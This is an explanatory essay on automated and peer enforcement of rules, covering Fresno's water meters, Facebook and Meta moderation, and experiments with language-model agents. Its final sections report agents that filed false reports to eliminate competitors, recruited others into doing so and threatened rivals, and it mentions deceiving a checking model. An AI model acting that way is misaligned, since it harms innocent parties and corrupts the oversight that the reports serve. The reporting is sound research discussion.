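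If expectations persisted after sanctions ended only when people had imposed them, the critics would have a much stronger case. Machines might still be worth using for rules important enough to enforce permanently, such as a ban on fraudulent payments, but they would be a poor way to teach civility on a forum. It would be worse still if expectations fell below those in groups that had never had sanctions, because that would be evidence of damage to the norm itself, which the day-care studies could not establish.

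The strongest evidence for the participant view would be that a machine's sanctions had a lasting effect only in groups that had voted for the machine. This would suggest that the machine's authority depends on its place in the community, and a company could not get the same effect by installing a more accurate system. If expectations faded equally after sanctions from machines and from people, the weakness would be in sanctions generally, and replacing the machine with a person would not help.

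A machine might also have a stronger effect than a person. Chen, Zeng and Ma found that critics had more effect when they were uninvolved, and a machine may look more detached than any human bystander. If the finding extends to machines, a system that judged correctly would be more effective, but false positives would do more harm because onlookers would learn a mistaken rule more readily from a machine than from a person.

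## What happens when a rule is enforced almost every time

Since the mid-1990s, Fresno, California, has let households water their lawns on only three nights a week in summer. The city relied on five part-time inspectors to enforce the rule. In the summer of 2016, 68% of households used more than 300 gallons in an hour at a forbidden time at least once, and the city penalised 0.4% of violations. It could have caught far more, because by 2013 it had put a smart meter in every single-family house that transmitted the household's water use every fifteen minutes.

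### Fresno switches on its meters

*Man vs. Machine* (Browne, Gazze and colleagues, 2023) reports the experiment that the Cato Institute brief summarised. The researchers worked with city officials to test near-total enforcement from July to September 2018. A lottery assigned households to twelve groups, and the analysis covered 88,904 households. In three groups, inspectors went on enforcing the rule as before. In the other nine, the city used the meters to detect every hour of heavy use at a forbidden time and posted a notice within days giving the time and the amount.

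Water meters don't show whether water went to a sprinkler or a shower, so the city had to define heavy use. The researchers tried thresholds of 300, 500 and 700 gallons an hour. The standard penalties were a warning for a household's first month with a violation, a $50 fine for the second and a $100 fine for the third. For some groups, the researchers cut the fines to half or a quarter of those amounts. Every household learned beforehand which arrangement applied to it.

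| Outcome during the pilot | Inspectors, standard fines | Meters, all nine groups |
|---|---|---|
| Households that received a warning | 2% | 36% |
| Households that received a fine | 0.1% | 14% |
| Violations per household per month | 3.7 | 3.1 |
| Households with at least one violation in a month | 51% | 47% |
| Households that called to complain or dispute a notice, per month | 0.12% | 0.92% |

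Violations fell by 17% and water use by about 3%. Under the strictest version, with the 300-gallon threshold and standard fines, water use fell by 6.3%.

A 17% drop looks small given that the expected cost of a $50 fine rose from 20 cents at the old rate of detection to the full $50 with a meter. But the researchers counted all forbidden use above 300 gallons as a violation, although two thirds of the metered households faced no penalty until they reached 500 or 700 gallons. The city also penalised only the first violation in a month, so a household that had already received its notice could water without further penalty until the month ended. Many people also set a sprinkler timer at the start of summer and don't change it afterward.

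Smaller fines worked about as well as larger ones. This is hard to reconcile with the deterrence condition, in which halving the sanction matters most when detection is nearly certain. Water use fell soon after the city posted a notice, before any fine reached a bill, so much of the effect may have come from people learning that the city had noticed their water use. Some of the drop would have happened anyway, because use had often risen just before the notice, perhaps because of a leak or a special event. The fines were also easy to overlook because they appeared on the following month's bill and applied in only two of the three months.

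### Why the city gave it up

So many customers called that the city suspended penalties for the first twelve days of August to clear the backlog. Some called members of the city council, a few of whom worried about "Big Brother". The day after the pilot ended, the city stopped issuing fines. In April 2019 the council voted unanimously to halve the maximum fine to $100, allow more hours of watering, raise the threshold to 400 gallons and forbid fines based on meter readings. The city did not resume issuing fines until May 2020.

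Browne and colleagues report that complaints rose 1,102%, although the monthly rates in their results imply a rise of about 640%. Either way, fewer than one metered household in a hundred complained in a given month. Heavy users and wealthy households made a disproportionate share of the complaint calls. Households that didn't complain may still have disapproved of the system. Very few opted out of the pilot, but those that did moved to the strictest version of automated enforcement, so staying in is not evidence of consent.

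The figures suggest that people objected mainly to the sudden number of penalties, rather than to the machine. Warnings became eighteen times as common, while a household that received one was only about 50% more likely to call if a meter had caught it than if an inspector had. Even that difference may not be due to the meters, since inspectors and meters caught different households. Fresno never tried employing enough inspectors to catch everyone, so there is no comparison with equally strict human enforcement. The lottery also annoyed some callers, who asked why their neighbours faced different limits. The city had long fought over meters, and in 2006 a taxpayers' association sued to keep them out of homes.

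The definition of a violation also led to disputes. Some 176 calls came from people who contested a notice because they had been filling or draining a pool or spa. Others blamed hired gardeners or said they had not been at home. The meter recorded only high water use, so it could not confirm that someone was watering a lawn, as an inspector who saw a sprinkler running could. The system could therefore catch every use above its threshold and still penalise people who had not watered at all.

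In Fresno, machine enforcement led the council to relax, within seven months, a rule that had stood for over twenty years. Critics expect such enforcement to make rules harder to revise, but Fresno's residents had elected the council and could call its members. Users of an online platform have no comparable power over its owners, so an unpopular system can last much longer there.

### Deleting and hiding comments on Facebook

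*Automated Content Moderation Increases Adherence to Community Guidelines* (Horta Ribeiro, Cheng and West, 2023) examined 412 million public comments that American adults posted on Facebook between June and August 2022. Cheng worked for Meta, which owns Facebook. A classifier from the generation before today's language models scored each comment from 0 to 1 for how likely it was to break Facebook's rule against violence and incitement.

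Two thresholds determined what happened next. If a comment passed the lower one, Facebook hid it from anyone who had not changed their settings from the default to show all comments. If it passed the higher one, Facebook deleted it and warned the author. An author who had broken the rules once recently also could not post for a day. Other users saw no sign that a deleted comment had existed.

The effect of such a system is hard to measure. People who write threats differ from people who don't, so comparing the two groups would reveal little about moderation, and a randomised trial would mean deliberately leaving some threats online. Horta Ribeiro and colleagues instead compared people whose comments scored just above and just below the thresholds for deletion. Suppose Facebook deletes comments that score 0.90 or more. A comment at 0.901 is almost the same as one at 0.899, and the people who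 wrote them are likely to be similar, but Facebook deletes only the first. If the two groups then behave differently, the deletion is the likely cause.

Some comments below the threshold were deleted because users reported them, and other systems spared some above it. The researchers corrected for this by dividing the change in later behaviour by the change in the chance of deletion. Suppose, hypothetically, that crossing the threshold raises the chance of deletion from 20% to 70%, and that people whose comments score just above it commit 0.06 fewer violations on average in the following week. The threshold changed the outcome for half of them, so each deletion prevented an average of 0.06 ÷ 0.5 = 0.12 violations.

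In the results, a violation is a comment that Facebook itself later hid or deleted.

| Later behaviour | Effect of deleting | Level just below the deletion threshold | Effect of hiding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violations in threads with up to 20 earlier comments | 0.95 fewer | 1.5 | None detected |
| Comments in those threads | 13 fewer | 28 | None detected |
| Violations in longer threads | None detected | – | None detected |
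| Violations by a first-time offender, 7 days | 0.12 fewer | 0.23 | None detected |
| Violations by a first-time offender, 28 days | 0.19 fewer | – | None detected |
| Posts and comments by a first-time offender, 7 days | 4.6 fewer | 13 | None detected |
| Posts and comments by a first-time offender, 28 days | None detected | – | None detected |

First-time offenders posted less for a week or two and then returned to their usual rate, but they continued to break the rule less often. Repeat offenders committed 0.28 fewer violations over 28 days. Deletion seems to have discouraged people from breaking the rule without driving them off the platform. But someone who learned to phrase threats so that the classifier missed them would also appear to break the rule less often.

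Deletion acted as a sanction on the author, but its effect on other people in a short thread was probably preventive. They committed 0.88 fewer violations after a deletion, yet they couldn't have learned from a sanction that left no trace. More likely, nobody was there to provoke them. The conversations also became much shorter, which left fewer chances to break the rule.

Hiding had no detectable effect on anyone. This fits the idea that people have to recognise a sanction for it to work, since Facebook warned only authors whose comments it deleted. But the hidden comments near the lower threshold were also milder, and hiding might work better on worse ones. The estimates for deletion may be too low, because comments just under the higher threshold were usually hidden, so the study compared deleting with hiding rather than with doing nothing.

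### Meta replaces reviewers with language models

Meta has since begun to hand this work to large language models. In December 2025, Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025) said the new models were still being tested and that the transition was planned to take several years. On 19 March 2026, Meta's *Transforming content enforcement with AI* (2026) said models would take over only where they had consistently outperformed existing methods. People would still write the rules, check the models and decide final appeals over disabled accounts. The same day, Bloomberg's *Meta to Reduce Role of Outside Content Moderators in Favor of AI* (2026) reported that the company would soon rely less on outside contractors.

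The change has been quick. The Decoder's *Meta employees warn AI moderation rollout is too fast* cites a Financial Times report that language models replaced about half of Meta's human review requests in 2025, and that the company wants to exceed 90% for some types of content by the end of 2026. heise online's *Meta increasingly relies on AI moderation instead of human reviewers* (2026) gives the same proportions but doesn't say when the models reached the first. The 2025 date is doubtful because Meta was still describing tests in December.

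Meta claims that the new systems make 13% fewer mistakes than people and find 10% more violations. It says that in early tests on adult sexual solicitation, its models caught over twice as many violations as human reviewers and made over 60% fewer mistakes. Meta also expects gains outside English, because the new systems cover languages spoken by 98% of people online, whereas the old ones covered about 80 languages.

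Some Meta staff disagree. One told the Financial Times that the models still removed or quietly hid harmless posts, and that such a rapid change needed more oversight. On 25 November 2026 the Guardian published interviews with several employees. *Meta Insiders Concerned Over A.I. Content Moderation Push* (Heer, 2026) quotes the Guardian's account of "skeleton teams", some of which had lost half or two thirds of their members. *Meta’s Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) reports that employees also said the software struggled with nuance, especially in languages other than English. Meta answered with the 13% and 10% figures and called any claim of political bias baseless.

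Both accounts could be accurate. An average improvement of 13% can hide worse results in particular languages or on political posts, which are the cases the employees described. The total number of mistakes can also rise while the error rate falls. If reviewers judge a million posts and get 5% wrong, they make 50,000 mistakes. A system with a 13% lower error rate that judges two million posts makes 87,000. Știrile ProTV's *Avertisment din interiorul Meta* cites a Guardian report in which one employee warned that automated systems work so much faster than people that their mistakes can spread further.

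Evidence from outside Meta is thin. Repro Uncensored, a group that monitors online censorship, recorded 210 account removals on Meta's platforms in all of 2025 and 657 in the first half of 2026, about six times the earlier rate, according to *Meta insiders warn AI moderation push risks sweeping political consequences* (2026). But the group counts only the cases it learns of, so greater publicity could account for part of the rise. A removal is also not necessarily a mistake. Meta said that most of the removals in Brazil followed court orders or election rules, according to Arab 48's *Meta Employees Warn of Growing Removal of Political Content by AI* (2026).

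### How an accurate system can be wrong half the time

An error rate that sounds low can still produce many wrongful sanctions, because most posts break no rule. If 1,000 of 100,000 posts break a rule, a system that catches 95% of violations and wrongly flags 1% of innocent posts will correctly remove 950 posts. It will also remove 990 of the 99,000 innocent posts, so more than half of its removals will be false positives.

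The proportion depends on how common violations are as well as on the system.

| Violations per 100,000 posts | Innocent posts flagged | Correct removals | Wrong removals | Share of removals that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1% | 950 | 990 | 51% |
| 1,000 | 0.1% | 950 | 99 | 9% |
| 100 | 1% | 95 | 999 | 91% |
| 100 | 0.1% | 95 | 100 | 51% |

If a community breaks the rule less often and the system stays the same, a growing share of the system's sanctions will fall on people who did nothing wrong. The designer would have to make the system more cautious as violations became rarer.

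Meta's reported results resemble the second row. In the third quarter of 2025, it removed less than 1% of what people posted, and about one removal in ten was a mistake, so less than 0.1% of everything posted was removed in error. People post hundreds of billions of times in a quarter, and even at this low rate, up to 100 million of every hundred billion posts could be wrongly removed. Meta estimates the share of mistaken removals from samples of removed content, which it judges by its own standards, so that figure does not measure how many violations it missed.

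Meta lowered its error rate partly by enforcing less. In January 2025 it announced that it would allow more speech, and Meta's *Integrity Reports, Second Quarter 2025* (2025) says that enforcement mistakes in the United States fell by more than 75% as a result. A platform that wants to catch almost every violation has to accept more false positives unless its software also gets better at distinguishing violations from permitted posts. Software can also suddenly get worse. Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) mentions a bug in late 2025 that briefly more than doubled the number of false positives.

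If a system removes 95% of posts that break a rule and 1% of innocent posts, the false positives hardly weaken deterrence, because breaking the rule still raises the chance of removal by 94 percentage points. The greater danger is that false positives will lead people to misunderstand the rule.

A forum that bans threats might use a system that tends to flag the word "shoot". The system would remove posts by photographers and football fans as well as by people making threats. Members might dismiss random mistakes as noise, but these mistakes involve the same word, so members will reasonably conclude that the forum forbids it. They will then avoid the word or misspell it. People who make threats in other words will also learn to avoid "shoot", without learning that the forum bans threats.

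If the forum replaces each removed post with a public notice, members will see 1,940 notices when there were only 1,000 violations, and may also think that others break the rule almost twice as often as they do. That belief can lead to more violations, since Gächter and colleagues found that people who saw others break a rule became more likely to break it. Removing posts without a notice avoids this, but then onlookers learn nothing about the rule. A short public explanation with each removal would help them more, provided that it gave the real reason. Meta's employees told the Guardian that the reasons for some decisions were hard to trace even inside the company, according to Arab 48.

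### Behaviour where the machine is absent

When a rule is enforced almost every time, people may comply only while the system can catch them, so lower violation rates do not show that the norm has changed. To find out whether it has, researchers have to look at times and places the system does not cover. The Facebook study can't do this because the classifier kept scoring every comment during the 28 days of observation.

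The Fresno study continued after the pilot, and in October and November 2018, when the summer restrictions no longer applied, households from the metered groups still used about 290 gallons a month less than the others. The saving shrank to about 50 gallons a month between December and February, too little to distinguish from chance. A lasting change in behaviour doesn't necessarily mean that a norm has changed, because someone who reprograms a sprinkler in August to avoid a fine may simply leave it that way in October. Behaviour also outlasted the fine in the day-care studies, though there parents kept arriving late.

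If the meters had strengthened a norm of saving water, that norm might have spread to the neighbours. Browne and colleagues found no sign that households saved more water when a larger share of their neighbours was under automated enforcement. The test was weak, because the notices were private and people can't easily see how much water their neighbours use.

Watering rules apply only during some hours of the week, which allows another comparison. In *Automated Enforcement of Irrigation Regulations and Social Pressure for Water Conservation*, West, Fairlie and colleagues studied a utility that sent automated warnings to households whose use exceeded a cutoff. Comparing households just above and just below the cutoff, they found that a warning reduced water use substantially, by 31% according to Browne and colleagues. But some households moved part of their use into hours the rule did not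 cover, a shift that Browne and colleagues did not find in Fresno. Watering at permitted hours is legal, but the shift suggests that these households were trying to avoid a penalty rather than save water.

The same utility had also sent some randomly chosen customers reports that relied on social pressure instead of a penalty. The reports saved much less water, but they saved it at all hours, including those no rule covered. A utility that only needs to reduce demand at certain times would do better with the automated warnings. If it wants people to regard waste as wrong, the reports look more promising, although water use alone cannot show whether customers' expectations of one another changed.

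## Can AI agents police one another?

On a marketplace or social network full of AI agents, a company would have to spend heavily to check everything each agent does, but the agents already see much of one another's conduct. If they sanctioned violations themselves, enforcement would grow with the number of agents. This would fail if agents refused to sanction anyone or used sanctions for their own advantage.

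Köster and colleagues' berry-eating agents learned to punish, but they earned points for hitting marked offenders. Other researchers have studied what language models do when punishing is optional and uses up their own resources.

### Agents that may punish but don't have to

In *Corrupted by Reasoning*, Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025) let language models choose between a group with sanctions and one without. Seven agents running the same model played 15 rounds of a public goods game. In each round, every agent joined one of the two groups, received 20 tokens and decided how many to contribute to its group's pot. The pot grew by 60%, and the members shared it equally. Members of the group with sanctions had another 20 tokens to keep or spend on rewarding and punishing one another. Each token spent on a reward gave another member one token, and each token spent on punishment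 took away three. If all seven joined this group and spent nothing on sanctions, each would earn 52 tokens a round when everyone contributed all 20 tokens and 40 when nobody contributed.

The prompts explained the rules without suggesting a goal. Agents could see what others had contributed in recent rounds, but the researchers shuffled the agents' names every round, so no agent could track a repeat offender or build a good reputation. The human figures below come from an earlier experiment with the same structure.

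| Players | Chose the group with sanctions | Average contribution (of 20) | Contributed 5 or less | Punishments per reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 93% (final rounds) | 18.3 | Close to 0% (final rounds) | 1.66 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 100% | 18.7 | 0% | 0.06 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 98% | 14.3 | 0% | 0.05 |
| GPT-4o | 98% | 13.7 | 0% | 0.00 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 59% | 14.9 | 0% | 0.50 |
| o1-mini | 28% | 5.4 | 69% | 0.60 |
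| o1-preview | 48% | 9.2 | 51% | 0.08 |
| o3-mini, low effort | 43% | 9.3 | 7% | 0.22 |
| o3-mini, medium effort | 100% | 11.1 | 0% | 0.71 |
| o3-mini, high effort | 70% | 12.6 | 30% | 0.88 |

People punished more often than they rewarded, while every model rewarded more often than it punished. One reason is that the first four models in the table gave one another little to punish. Rewards also leave the group's total unchanged, because a token only changes hands, whereas each token spent on punishment removes four from it. But deterring a free rider takes more tokens in rewards than in punishment. In a full group, an agent that contributes nothing instead of 20 tokens gains about 15. The others can cancel that gain with six tokens of punishment, or they can give every contributor 16 tokens in rewards and the free rider none. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues question whether the models understood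 deterrence or merely favoured pleasant interactions.

The last five rows describe reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. They generally cooperated less than the others, and o1-mini mostly avoided sanctions. Its output included the argument that contributing nothing would maximise its own payoff, which is correct for a selfish player in a group without sanctions. At high effort, o3-mini had the highest ratio of punishment to reward of any model. Its groups earned an average of 37 tokens a round, less than the 40 they would have had with no cooperation and no sanctions. This resembles the finding by Alsobay and colleagues that punishment can raise contributions among people and still leave them poorer.

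The results show that better reasoning doesn't automatically make an agent willing to pay for enforcement. They can't establish how today's reasoning models behave, because the researchers could afford only one run each for o1-preview and for o3-mini at high effort, and all the models tested date from early 2025 or before.

Agents that punish may also pick the wrong target. In *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games*, Teo (2026) had models from a single open family, Qwen 2.5, with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters, play the four-player public goods game described earlier. In the version with punishment, Teo reports that agents punished contributors and that the punishment had no effect.

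The rest of the study suggests that sanctions might have had so little effect because the models didn't respond to what happened during the game. "Level-k" refers to how many steps ahead a player reasons about other players' reasoning. Teo argues that a model settles on one level for each type of game and keeps to it whatever happens. In the version without punishment, people's contributions fell by 0.91 tokens a round as they learned that others were giving less, while the models' contributions stayed steady or rose slightly. When Teo asked the largest model how much it would give if others gave various amounts, its answers tracked those amounts about as closely as people's do, but it didn't adjust this way during the game.

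People in some societies also fine cooperators, so this fault isn't unique to machines. Teo's paper is a working draft about one family of fairly small models. It cites a benchmark in which more capable models did change their play in a known final round, so stronger agents may respond to penalties that had no effect on these models.

### What agents do on a network of their own

Moltbook, which opened in January 2026, is a social network where AI agents post, comment and vote while people only watch. It looks like Reddit, with thousands of topic communities. Each agent has a human owner, who usually runs it with an open-source program called OpenClaw. Every half hour or so, the agent fetches a checklist from Moltbook's server and carries out the steps.

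In *OpenClaw Agents on Moltbook*, Manik and Wang (2026) looked for signs that agents on the platform correct one another. They studied 39,026 posts and 5,712 comments by 14,490 agents. They counted a post as containing instructions if it used any term from a list that included "run", "should" and "how to", and 18.4% of posts did. They sorted comments the same way, counting those with terms such as "unsafe", "risky" or "against rules" as enforcing a norm. Most comments fitted no category, and endorsements outnumbered warnings. But warnings made up a larger share of the replies to posts with instructions than of the replies to other posts. Manik and Wang interpret this as selective social regulation that arose without human moderators.

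Zerhoudi, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues (2026), in *Form Without Function*, reached nearly the opposite conclusion using a much larger collection of 1.3 million posts and 6.7 million comments. Only 1,084 of the comments had received a downvote, the site's simplest way to express disapproval. Posts had received 3.16 million upvotes and 19,340 downvotes, so downvotes made up about 0.6% of votes on posts, compared with the usual 10% to 20% on Reddit.

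The few downvotes mostly missed the worst offenders. Zerhoudi and colleagues used a classifier to find the ten authors who produced the most toxic, manipulative or malicious content. These authors received 368 upvotes for every downvote, compared with roughly 190 for the average author in the same sample. Of the 218 downvotes the ten received, 165 went to a single account whose content was 99% harmful. That account still received 36 upvotes for every downvote.

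### How far method explains the disagreement

Keyword matching may have produced some of the pattern Manik and Wang found. A post that advises agents to use a strong password counts as an instruction, and a comment agreeing that weak passwords are risky counts as a warning. Posts about computer security probably contain many instructions and also attract comments with words like "unsafe", even when nobody objects. Manik and Wang call the difference significant but report no statistical test.

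Counting downvotes has the opposite weakness, because Moltbook's agents hardly voted at all. Zerhoudi and colleagues report that 97.3% of comments had no upvotes. The agents' checklist covered reading, commenting and posting, but until about 1 March voting was only suggested in a separate file. The missing downvotes may therefore reflect the checklist more than any tolerance of bad conduct.

Zerhoudi and colleagues also examined what agents wrote, which allows a fairer comparison. They used a language model trained on human debates to classify how each comment related to the message before it. The model found no argumentative connection in 65% of cases and a conflict in only 0.01%. It may not classify a polite warning as a conflict, but such a low rate would be surprising if agents regularly challenged one another.

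*MoltNet* (Feng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) helps to reconcile the two accounts because it examines how agents reacted to one obvious nuisance. Agents flooded Moltbook with automated posts that created units of a digital token, and these made up 96% of all posts on 9 February. Feng and colleagues found 886 distinct posts discussing the flood in communities unrelated to cryptocurrency, of which 305 were complaints. One agent wrote that "every other post is mbc-20 mint spam". Complaints came from 21 of the 30 affected communities that discussed the spam, and also from 30 communities it had never reached.

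Agents can thus object in words, even on behalf of others, without using the voting buttons. But such objections were rare. The platform had almost 600,000 token posts that month, about 2,000 for every complaint.

| Study | What counted as enforcement | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Manik and Wang | Comments containing warning words | Larger share of replies when a post contained instructions |
| Zerhoudi and colleagues | Downvotes; comments in conflict with the previous message | Almost none of either |
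| Feng and colleagues | Posts complaining about token spam | 305 of 886 posts that discussed it |

Much of the disagreement comes from differences in method. Warnings could be more common under some posts than others and still be rare everywhere. None of this evidence shows that agents' objections restrained anyone. Manik and Wang acknowledge that they don't know whether the other agents that read the instructions carried them out. Owners can also tell their agents what to write, so some of the objections may have come from people.

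### Rules that agents followed and rules they ignored

Zerhoudi and colleagues compared agents' behaviour on Moltbook before and after each of six changes to the site's instruction files. On 8 February the site limited agents to three posts, 20 comments and one new community in their first day, and newcomers' average number of first-day actions fell from 33 to 4. On 14 February it banned cryptocurrency promotion in its largest community, where such posts then fell from about 24,000 a day to 4,200. The files had always encouraged agents to upvote good posts and correct bad ones, but with little visible result. Zerhoudi and colleagues conclude that agents respond to hard limits but not to soft guidance.

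Their data support a slightly different distinction, between instructions that are part of the agents' regular routine and those that aren't. The cryptocurrency ban was a sentence in an instruction file, and its effect didn't last. Total posting fell at the same time, so cryptocurrency's share of posts dropped only from 40.5% to 35.7%, and it reached 53% after another change later that month. Around 1 March, a new checklist told agents not to post merely because time had passed, and the number of posts roughly halved. That instruction was also only a sentence, but it was part of the routine that agents carried out every half hour.

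The same checklist made upvoting an explicit step. The share of comments with an upvote rose from 4.4% to 4.8%, while the share of posts with an upvote fell slightly. This is weak evidence that agents will judge one another when a checklist tells them to. The comparisons had no control group, several changes overlapped, and only four days of observation followed the last change.

If agents mostly just follow their routine, a platform might get them to sanction one another by adding that step to it. The platform would then have to worry about how they used the power.

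### Giving agents the power to remove one another

Ye and Steinhardt (2026), in *Norm Enforcement for AI Agents*, tested that power in three simulated environments, each lasting 15 rounds.

- **Marketing.** Between 16 and 64 agents advertise products on a social network. In each round, 64 simulated users vote for their favourite post, and an agent's reward is its number of votes. The norms come from Meta's advertising standards and forbid deceptive claims, among other things.
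- **Chatbots.** Agents compete in pairs to answer the same request, and five simulated users choose the better answer. The norms come from OpenAI's policies.
- **Fishing.** Between 4 and 20 agents share a lake of 3,000 fish and can each take up to 100 a round. The norms come from a United Nations code for responsible fishing. If 20 agents all take the maximum, 1,000 fish remain and grow back to 1,200, and the next round empties the lake.

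An agent could report any other agent and give a reason. A removed agent took no further part and earned nothing more. Agents could see who had been removed but never learned who had reported whom.

Half the agents in each simulation were meant to be compliant and half non-compliant. The researchers made non-compliant agents in two ways. They trained some on 20,000 examples of bad advice and insecure code, which had nothing to do with the simulations, because earlier research had found that such narrow training can make a model misbehave elsewhere. The compliant agents in those simulations had the same amount of training on good advice and secure code. The researchers gave the other non-compliant agents one of three increasingly blunt prompts. The first was an instruction to win at all costs, the second hinted at abusing the reporting system, and the third was a direct instruction to use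 it as a weapon. Testing these four kinds of non-compliant agent in three environments made 12 settings.

A language model judged after the fact whether each agent had broken a norm. It agreed with a stronger judge in 81% to 89% of cases. Because it tended to miss violations, some reports that the researchers counted as false were probably correct.

In the simplest arrangement, one report was enough to remove an agent. The agents trained on bad advice and insecure code broke more norms than their counterparts, and in the marketing and chatbot environments they also filed many more false reports. Compliant agents were removed from those two environments nearly as fast as violators. Nobody had trained or told the non-compliant agents to abuse the system, but some of them, and none of the compliant agents, wrote in their reasoning that a report could eliminate a competitor. A few non-compliant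 agents also tried to recruit others to file reports or threatened their rivals. A second model family, OpenAI's GPT-OSS, showed much the same pattern of reporting.

In the fishing environment, the agents with the same bad training reported mostly real violators. Ye and Steinhardt think this was strategic. Removing any rival helps an advertiser, whereas a fisher gains most by removing whoever is emptying the lake. Another possible reason is that every harvest appears as a number, so overfishing is easier to identify than a deceptive advertisement. But visibility alone can't explain the result, because agents told to win at all costs filed mostly false reports in this environment too. Those simulations collapsed within three rounds because the agents had removed most of one another.

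In early trials in the chatbot environment, compliant agents concentrated on writing good answers and rarely reported an opponent, even when its answer plainly broke a norm. The researchers had to add an instruction to consider whether the last opponent had done anything that deserved a report. This fits the evidence from Moltbook that agents seldom enforce norms unless their instructions mention enforcement.

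### Five ways to handle a report

Ye and Steinhardt compared five mechanisms, which they named as follows.

- **Naive** removes anyone who attracts a report.
- **Checked** has a very small language model examine each report, and removes the accused only if the model finds a clear violation.
- **Backfire** does the same but removes the reporter if the report fails the check.
- **RepVote** gives each agent a reliability score based on its past reports, and checks an accusation only when the agents behind it have enough reliability between them.
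- **EscRepVote** works like RepVote but lowers the score more steeply with each further false report.

The reliability score resembles the share of an agent's reports that turned out to be valid. New agents have no record, so the formula treats each as if it had already filed two valid reports and one false one. If *v* is the number of valid reports since then, the score is

reliability = (2 + *v*) ÷ (3 + *v* + penalty).

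RepVote sets the penalty equal to the number of false reports, so valid and false reports have equal weight. A stricter version multiplies that number by 3. EscRepVote adds 3 to the penalty for the first false report, 6 for the second, 9 for the third and so on.

Suppose an agent has filed 5 valid reports and 10 false ones. The numerator of its score is 7 in every version. With equal weights, the denominator is 3 + 5 + 10 = 18 and the score is 0.39. With the heavier weight on false reports, the denominator is 3 + 5 + 30 = 38 and the score is 0.18. With escalation, the penalty is 3 × (1 + 2 + … + 10) = 165, so the denominator is 173 and the score is 0.04.

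A new agent starts with a score of 2 ÷ 3, or 0.67. An accusation triggers a check when the scores of the agents supporting it total at least that much, so a newcomer can trigger one alone. The agent with 10 false reports would need one supporter with the same record under equal weights, and 16 under escalation.

Escalation is meant to stop an agent from building trust with honest reports and then using it to pass off false ones. The table shows how many of 300 reports could be false without the agent's score ever falling below its starting value.

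| Version | Penalty after *f* false reports | Score after 5 valid and 10 false | False reports possible among 300 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights (RepVote) | *f* | 0.39 | 100 |
| Heavier weight on false reports | 3 × *f* | 0.18 | 42 |
| Escalating weight (EscRepVote) | 3 × (1 + 2 + … + *f*) | 0.04 | 9 |

Ye and Steinhardt analysed the middle version mathematically but didn't include it in the simulations.

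The reliability score determines how many accusations reach the small, fallible model that checks whether they are true. This matters because even an accurate moderation system can be wrong half the time if most of the cases it checks are innocent. Suppose the model confirms 80% of true accusations and 10% of false ones. If it receives 100 true and 400 false accusations, the system removes 80 violators and 40 innocent agents. If reliability scores screen out 300 of the false accusations, the system removes the same 80 violators and only 10 innocent agents.

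### Which mechanism did best

The researchers tracked the share of violators and the share of innocent agents that each mechanism had removed by each round, and combined these into one score. A mechanism scores 1 if it does no better than removing agents at random, and 2 if the share of violators removed is always twice the share of innocent agents removed. The first three columns of figures are for the agents that had the bad training.

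| Mechanism | Marketing | Chatbots | Fishing | Lowest score in all 12 settings | Settings where it came first |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naive | 1.33 | 1.10 | 3.14 | 0.74 | 0 |
| Checked | 1.89 | 1.89 | 3.76 | 0.92 | 2 |
| Backfire | 1.95 | 0.72 | 4.23 | 0.72 | 5 |
| RepVote | 2.30 | 1.41 | 7.65 | 1.25 | 1 |
| EscRepVote | 2.76 | 2.39 | 4.47 | 1.77 | 4 |

EscRepVote came first or second in 11 of the 12 settings and never scored below 1.77. It did less checking than Checked in eight settings, because it ignored many reports from unreliable agents. The naive mechanism was worse than random in five settings.

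Backfire ranked first more often than any other mechanism, but it did worse than random in one setting. It works well when non-compliant agents flood the system with false reports, because each false report can remove the agent that filed it. However, it can also remove an agent for an honest mistake, or because the checking model made one. In the chatbot environment with badly trained agents, it removed innocent agents proportionally faster than violators. An operator who knows that most false reports are malicious might prefer Backfire, but EscRepVote is safer when the operator doesn't know what kind of agents to expect.

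Small differences between the mechanisms mean little. The main results average eight runs per setting. When the researchers ran EscRepVote four more times to test other penalty factors, the standard version scored 3.40 in the marketing setting and 3.13 in a chatbot setting, compared with 2.76 and 3.93 earlier. Gaps of this size separate the first and second mechanisms in several settings. The exact ranking is therefore less secure than the broad conclusion that it helps both to check reports and to remember who filed false ones.

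### Problems that the simulations leave out

Escalation may eventually silence honest agents. Under the formula, the score of any agent that keeps making mistakes, however rarely, falls towards zero. If 5% of an honest agent's reports fail the check, its score drops below the starting value after about 120 reports and keeps falling. The agent could then no longer trigger a check alone, even though a newcomer could. This problem has little time to appear in simulations of 15 rounds. A platform could let old mistakes expire, but this would also help patient abusers.

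In the simulations, removal was final and nobody could join later. On an open platform, an operator whose agent had a bad reputation could register another agent, which would start at 0.67. A low score also matters only if the agent stays active. According to Zerhoudi and colleagues, 93% of the Moltbook agents that had acted at least five times had become inactive before the last two days of a 40-day period.

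Ye and Steinhardt acknowledge that a sophisticated agent could try to deceive the checking model directly, which their non-compliant agents didn't attempt. Their mathematical analysis covers only a single agent that files false reports at a steady rate, not agents that coordinate or adapt to their current score. Half of each population was non-compliant, and where violators are rarer, a larger share of accusations would probably be false.

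Researchers also judged the mechanisms by which agents they removed. A community can become more orderly because its worst members are gone, even if the remaining members have learned nothing. To show that peer reporting supports a norm among agents, researchers would have to find that the remaining agents break the rule less often because of what they expect of one another.

### What a field test would need

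A field test needs a platform where agents belong to many owners and compete for something of value. The researchers should assign whole communities to different arrangements at random, since removing one agent changes conditions for all its neighbours. Some communities would have no reporting, some would have reporting with a simple check, and some would use reliability scores. A further group should have central monitoring only, so that the test could show whether peer reporting is better than ordinary moderation as well as better than nothing.

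Moltbook in its first weeks would have been a poor place to test this. One community held 63% of all posts, and half of the communities had at most two posts. Feng and colleagues counted only 190 communities with at least 100 posts. The platform also kept changing its instructions, which a test would have to hold constant.

The researchers would need to know about violations that nobody reported. They could have people audit a random sample of posts without telling them which arrangement applied. If 1% of posts break a rule, an audit of 10,000 posts per arrangement would find about 100 violations. If communities were alike, a fall to 50 would be hard to attribute to chance. Communities differ, so the sample would have to be larger. The researchers could also plant some agents that break a harmless test rule at a known rate and others that never break it, then measure how often each kind is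 reported.

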